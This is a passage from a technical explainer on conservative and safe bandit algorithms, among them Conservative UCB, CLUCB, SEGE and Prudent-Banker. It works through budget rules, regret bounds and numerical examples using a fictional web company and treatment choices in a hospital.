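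The published experiments test only the linear version. One uses NASA data on ageing lithium-ion batteries, with electric current as the dose, voltage change as the benefit and temperature as the harm. A language model turns recent readings into 2,048 numbers that describe the battery's state. Dragazis and Pacchiano fitted a linear model to about half the data and treated the fitted parameters as the truth when they evaluated the algorithm on the rest. The experiment shows that the method can run with thousands of variables, but not how well the safety guarantee holds when a real battery departs from the linear model.

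## What does it cost never to do much worse than a known baseline?

Wu and colleagues' fictional company, Zonlex, must limit lost revenue rather than a separate harm. If its default page has a mean reward of r_base, the running total of mean rewards must be at least (1 − α) · t · r_base after every round t. The learner may try a page it knows nothing about, because a surplus from the default page can offset losses from experiments. A strict limit on a separate harm would forbid this.

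### The budget rule

The budget after t rounds is the amount by which the learner is above the required total:

r(a_1) + … + r(a_t) − (1 − α) · t · r_base.

The constraint holds as long as the budget is never negative. Showing the default page adds α · r_base to the budget. Showing a page with mean reward r changes it by r − (1 − α) · r_base, which is negative if the page is much worse than the default.

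The true budget depends on the mean rewards of the other pages, which are unknown. Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, instead uses a guaranteed budget, computed with the lower end of each page's confidence interval in place of its mean reward. In each round it finds the page with the highest UCB index and computes what the guaranteed budget would be after showing that page. If the result is at least zero, it shows the page, and otherwise it shows the default.

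Suppose the default page has a known mean reward of 0.5 and α = 0.1, so the required total reward grows by 0.45 per visitor. The only new page has a reward that could be as low as 0.

| Visitor | Guaranteed budget before | Guaranteed budget after showing the new page | Page shown | Guaranteed budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.45 | Default | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.40 | Default | 0.10 |
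| 9 | 0.40 | −0.05 | Default | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0 | New | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | −0.45 | Default | 0.05 |

At first, one visitor in ten sees the new page, as in an ordinary A/B test on 10% of the traffic. Once enough results have raised the lower end of the new page's confidence interval above zero, Conservative UCB also applies this higher value to earlier views of that page. The guaranteed budget then grows faster, and the new page can be shown to a larger share of visitors.

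### Why the extra regret is a separate term

Let the true mean reward of the new page be 0.6. With UCB1's confidence widths for a million visitors and accurate estimates, the lower end of its interval after n views is 0.6 − √(27.6/n), or zero if this is negative. The n views together reduce the guaranteed budget by at most

√(27.6n) − 0.15n,

where 0.15 is the difference between the new page's reward and the required 0.45. The uncertainty grows like √n, but the real surplus grows like n, so the surplus eventually wins. The reduction is largest after about 307 views, when it is about 46, and it is gone after about 1,230.

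Each view of the default page adds 0.05, so about 921 of them cover the largest reduction. Zonlex never needs the default page again after that. Those views lose 0.1 each, or about 92 in total. (If the estimates were a full width too low, the same calculation would give four times as much.)

Write Δ_base for the reward gap of the default page. The same steps give an extra regret of about

Δ_base · ln T / (2α · r_base · (Δ_base + α · r_base)),

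which is never more than ln T / (2α · r_base). Going from a million visitors to 100 million raises the loss in the example from 92 to about 123, while √T becomes ten times larger. A smaller α makes a much bigger difference:

| Permitted loss α | Views of the default page | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 921 | 92 |
| 0.01 | 13,200 | 1,320 |
| 0.001 | 137,000 | 13,700 |

A default page with a low reward hurts, as a small α does, because each view of it adds little to the budget. It helps if the default page is nearly optimal, because showing it then loses little.

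With K alternative pages, some may be worse than the required average and so never produce a surplus. But UCB stops showing a poor page after a limited number of views, which also limits how much of the budget the page can use up. Wu and colleagues prove that total regret is of order

√(KTL) + KL/(α · r_base),

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the usual bound for UCB, and the second is the price of the constraint. If the learner also has to estimate the default page's reward, the order stays the same.

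BudgetFirst, a simpler algorithm that Wu and colleagues use for comparison, shows only the default page until the budget could cover UCB's whole worst-case regret, then runs UCB without restrictions. For two pages and a million visitors, UCB1's regret bound is about 14,900. Each view of the default page adds 0.05 to the budget, so building up that much takes about 297,000 views and adds about 29,700 in regret. BudgetFirst's regret bound multiplies the square-root term by 1/(α · r_base), whereas Conservative UCB's bound adds a separate term because the algorithm builds up only enough budget for its next experiment.

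### How much of this is unavoidable

Wu and colleagues also prove that, unless r_base is too close to 0 or 1, any algorithm that meets the constraint has expected regret of at least

max( K/(51.5 · α · r_base), √(KT)/7.2 )

for some set of rewards. To see where the first expression comes from, suppose that every alternative is worse than the default by Δ. Ruling out that one of them is actually better by Δ takes about 1/Δ² views of each, at a total loss of about K/Δ. The constraint permits a total loss of only α · r_base · T. If Δ is less than about K/(α · r_base · T), the learner cannot afford the test. It may then miss a page that is better by Δ, which loses ΔT, or about K/(α · r_base). The number of rounds cancels out.

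With ten alternatives, a million visitors, r_base = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the first expression is about 4 and the second is about 441. The first is larger only when α is below about 0.0009. So if a company can tolerate a 10% loss, the constraint hardly affects the worst-case guarantee over a long run.

The proof uses the constraint only in the final round, so the same lower bound applies to a learner that can ignore the constraint before then. In simulations with five arms, however, a version of MOSS that met the constraint only at the end had much lower regret than Conservative UCB, because it explored early, breaking the constraint in those rounds.

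Everything above concerns mean rewards. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards the learner actually receives, and assumes that the default has a known constant reward. Without an assumption like this, the constraint is impossible to guarantee. For example, if the default page earned either 0 or 1 from each visitor, even a company that never experimented could be below 0.45 after the first visitor.

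### The linear version

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the budget rule to linear rewards. Its algorithm, CLUCB (conservative linear UCB), finds the same optimistic action as OFUL. It then computes the lowest total reward that any vector in the confidence ellipsoid would give to this action and the optimistic actions already played. If that total, plus the known rewards from baseline rounds, meets the requirement, CLUCB plays the optimistic action. Otherwise it plays the baseline, which may choose different actions in different rounds.

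The elliptical potential lemma takes the place of the separate widths in the page example. After m optimistic rounds, the reduction in the guaranteed budget is at most of order

d√m · log m − m(Δ_low + α · r_low),

where r_low is the baseline's lowest mean reward in any round and Δ_low is its smallest reward gap. This expression has a maximum at some m that depends on the problem but not on T. Since each baseline round adds at least α · r_low, the number of baseline rounds is at most of order d²/(α · r_low · (Δ_low + α · r_low)), up to logarithms of the problem's constants. The extra regret is therefore constant, while the corresponding term for Conservative UCB still grows with log T.

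The constant can be very large. For two drugs with the usual noise settings, α = 0.1, a baseline benefit of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the proof allows about 5.1 million baseline rounds, so its guarantee is not useful for a million patients.

CLUCB did far better than that in simulation. Kazerouni and colleagues used 100 actions in four dimensions, with the tenth-best action as the baseline, and averaged 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds. CLUCB played the baseline for an initial period, which was shorter for larger α, and then approached the unconstrained algorithm's performance. It met the constraint throughout the first 1,000 rounds, while the unconstrained algorithm violated it in a significant number of them.

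### Wasting less of the budget

A simulation by Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, suggests that most of Conservative UCB's extra regret arises because it greatly underestimates how much reward it has already earned. When they gave the algorithm access to the true budget, its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB, so the constraint itself did little to restrict exploration.

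Their algorithm corrects this by using observed rewards. The sum of m observed rewards differs from the sum of their means by about σ√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, however many unknown parameters there are. CLUCB estimates the same total from the ellipsoid and can be wrong by about σ√(dm). With d = 100, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, these errors are about 10 and 100, ignoring logarithms. The new algorithm still uses the ellipsoid to estimate the next action's reward, but that adds the error of only one round.

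The other change applies when the budget cannot cover the optimistic action. In those rounds, CLUCB plays the baseline, whose reward is already well known. The new algorithm instead looks for another action that the budget can cover and whose optimistic reward is higher than the baseline's, so that the round still produces useful data.

Garcelon and colleagues prove the same order of regret as for CLUCB, with better constants. In their main test, with ten arms, α = 0.05 and a million rounds, better accounting alone cut the regret of Conservative UCB by 43%, and a better choice of action alone cut it by 12%. Together, the two changes cut it by more than 51%. Of 70 random problems, this one showed the smallest improvement. In a linear problem with 100 dimensions, the two changes cut regret by 38%, nearly all of it from the choice of action.

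They also consider a manager who checks the total only at fixed intervals. If the manager checks after every 100 visitors, Zonlex can show the new page to the first ten immediately. Even if all ten bring in nothing, the budget falls to −4.5, and 90 views of the default page restore it to zero in time for the check. With long enough intervals, the extra term in the regret bound disappears.

### A floor in every round

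Under the stricter constraint in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, by Khezeli and Bitar, a surplus from earlier rounds cannot make up for a worse action later. Each action the learner plays must have a mean reward of at least b with high probability. The learner knows a baseline action whose mean reward is at least b_0, and b must be lower than b_0. If b were 0.45, Zonlex could not show the new page even to the tenth visitor, because the page's mean reward might be zero.

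Their algorithm, SEGE (Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation), instead explores with blends of actions:

(1 − ρ) · (safe action) + ρ · (random action).

Every patient gets the blended treatment, rather than one of two treatments chosen by a coin toss. In the simulation, the actions form a disc of radius 1 and θ has length at most 1. Any two actions are at most 2 apart, so replacing a fraction ρ of the baseline with any other action lowers the mean reward by at most 2ρ. The baseline's reward is 2.24 and the floor is 80% of that, 1.792. The learner can therefore use any ρ below 0.448/2 = 0.224 without knowing anything more about θ. Even the worst action in the disc, with a reward of 0.4, gives a blend with a mean reward of about 1.83 at ρ = 0.224.

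As data accumulate, SEGE replaces the baseline in the blend with the action that has the highest lower confidence bound, provided this bound is at least b_0.

SEGE exploits by playing the greedy action, which is the best one for the current estimate of θ, with no exploration bonus. It does so only if the lower end of that action's reward interval is at least b and the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix is at least c√t, for a constant c. Otherwise it explores.

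Each exploratory blend adds, on average, a fixed amount of information in every direction. About √T exploratory rounds are therefore enough to keep the eigenvalue above c√t, and each adds at most a constant to the regret. The floor rules out the greedy action only for a short time, because the best action has a reward of at least b_0, which exceeds the floor by at least b_0 − b.

In the greedy rounds, the squared error in the estimate of θ is of order log t/√t. The analysis assumes that the action set is an ellipsoid, so, as on the sphere, a small error in direction causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. Summing log t/√t over T rounds gives regret of order √T log T. If the loss were proportional to the error itself, the same amount of exploration would give a bound of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

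If b = (1 − α)b_0 and the failure probabilities add up to at most the permitted total, SEGE also meets the constraint on the running total. CLUCB meets that constraint but does not guarantee that each round stays above the floor. In 250 simulated runs, SEGE stayed above the floor in every round, while CLUCB fell below it early on. SEGE's regret grew faster at first because it has to meet the constraint in each round separately.

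### Rewards that follow no fixed distribution

In the problems discussed so far, an action's average past reward has helped predict its future rewards. In an adversarial bandit problem, rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, like the losses in online convex optimisation. The benchmark is again the best single action in hindsight. The learner chooses at random so that an opponent cannot predict its actions.

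Wu and colleagues adapt the budget rule to this setting, assuming the default has a fixed, known reward. The constraint now applies to the rewards received, so the learner can compute its past total exactly. It follows an ordinary adversarial algorithm whenever a reward of zero in that round would still satisfy the constraint, and plays the default otherwise.

Suppose the ordinary algorithm's regret after t rounds is about √(Kt), ignoring logarithms. The budget can fall short only while α · r_base · t is smaller than this, so for at most about K/(α · r_base)² rounds. With ten actions and α · r_base = 0.05, that is 4,000 rounds. In the stochastic setting, the comparable quantity is K/(α · r_base), which is 200 for the same values. Wu and colleagues left open whether the larger penalty is necessary.

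It is much stricter to require that the learner's expected total never fall more than a constant below the baseline's. With α = 0.1 and r_base = 0.5, the budget rule lets Zonlex lose up to 50,000 over a million visitors. If Zonlex may lose only 10 in total and has two alternative pages, the stochastic lower bound on regret is about 3,900 after a million visitors and 39,000 after ten million, which is linear growth. According to *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), Lattimore proved in general that constant regret against a single fixed action forces linear regret in the worst case.

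### A baseline that tries everything

*Best of Both Worlds* (2025), by Müller and colleagues, avoids this result by changing the baseline to one that chooses actions at random, each with probability at least δ. Following this baseline therefore produces some data on every action. Their algorithm has expected regret of at most 1 against such a baseline, for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1.

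A smaller δ here means that the baseline explores less, and regret grows like 1/√δ. With A actions, δ can be at most 1/A. This δ is different from a failure probability, where a smaller value gives a stronger guarantee and usually affects regret only through log(1/δ).

The square root arises because T rounds of the baseline may include only δT plays of a particular action. An average of δT readings has an error of about 1/√(δT), and an error of that size in every round adds up to √(T/δ). Hu and colleagues report that Müller and colleagues proved a lower bound of this order for any learner with constant regret against the baseline, and a larger upper bound of order √T/δ. For δ = 0.01 and a million rounds, the bounds are 10,000 and 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

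Prudent-Banker, the algorithm of Hu and colleagues, closes the gap with regret of order √(T · log A/δ), up to further logarithmic factors. Like its predecessor, it uses phased aggression. In each round it follows an ordinary adversarial learner with some small probability, called the weight, and otherwise follows the baseline. The weight starts at 1/R, where R is a bound on the ordinary learner's regret, so the expected loss relative to the baseline is at most 1.

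The phase ends when the data show that the baseline is behind some alternative by more than 2R. The ordinary learner is at most R behind that alternative, so it must be ahead of the baseline by at least R. Prudent-Banker then restarts the learner and doubles its weight. For R = 10,000, the first four phases are:

| Phase | Weight on the ordinary learner | Least gain over the baseline if the phase ends | Greatest loss if it is the last phase |
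|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.0008 | 8 | 8 |

If the run stops during phase 4, the learner has gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and lost at most 8, so it is at most 1 behind the baseline. The same bound holds for any number of phases. The weight reaches 1 after 14 doublings, so the phases multiply worst-case regret only by a logarithmic factor.

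Prudent-Banker also handles delayed results, which are common in medicine. Missing results could make the baseline look worse than it is, so the algorithm requires stronger evidence before it ends a phase. If D is the sum of all the delays, worst-case regret gains a term of order √(D/δ), and the bound on regret against the baseline rises from a constant to order log D.

Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 actions over 50,000 rounds, and its loss relative to the baseline stayed bounded with and without delays. But their baseline played the best fixed action about 90% of the time, so the test shows little about how quickly the algorithm abandons a poor baseline.

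The guarantee is also only as safe as the baseline. With δ = 0.01, a hospital's baseline must give every candidate treatment, including any harmful one, to at least 1% of patients on average. Constant regret means the hospital does almost no worse in total than this policy, which may be worse than always giving the standard treatment.
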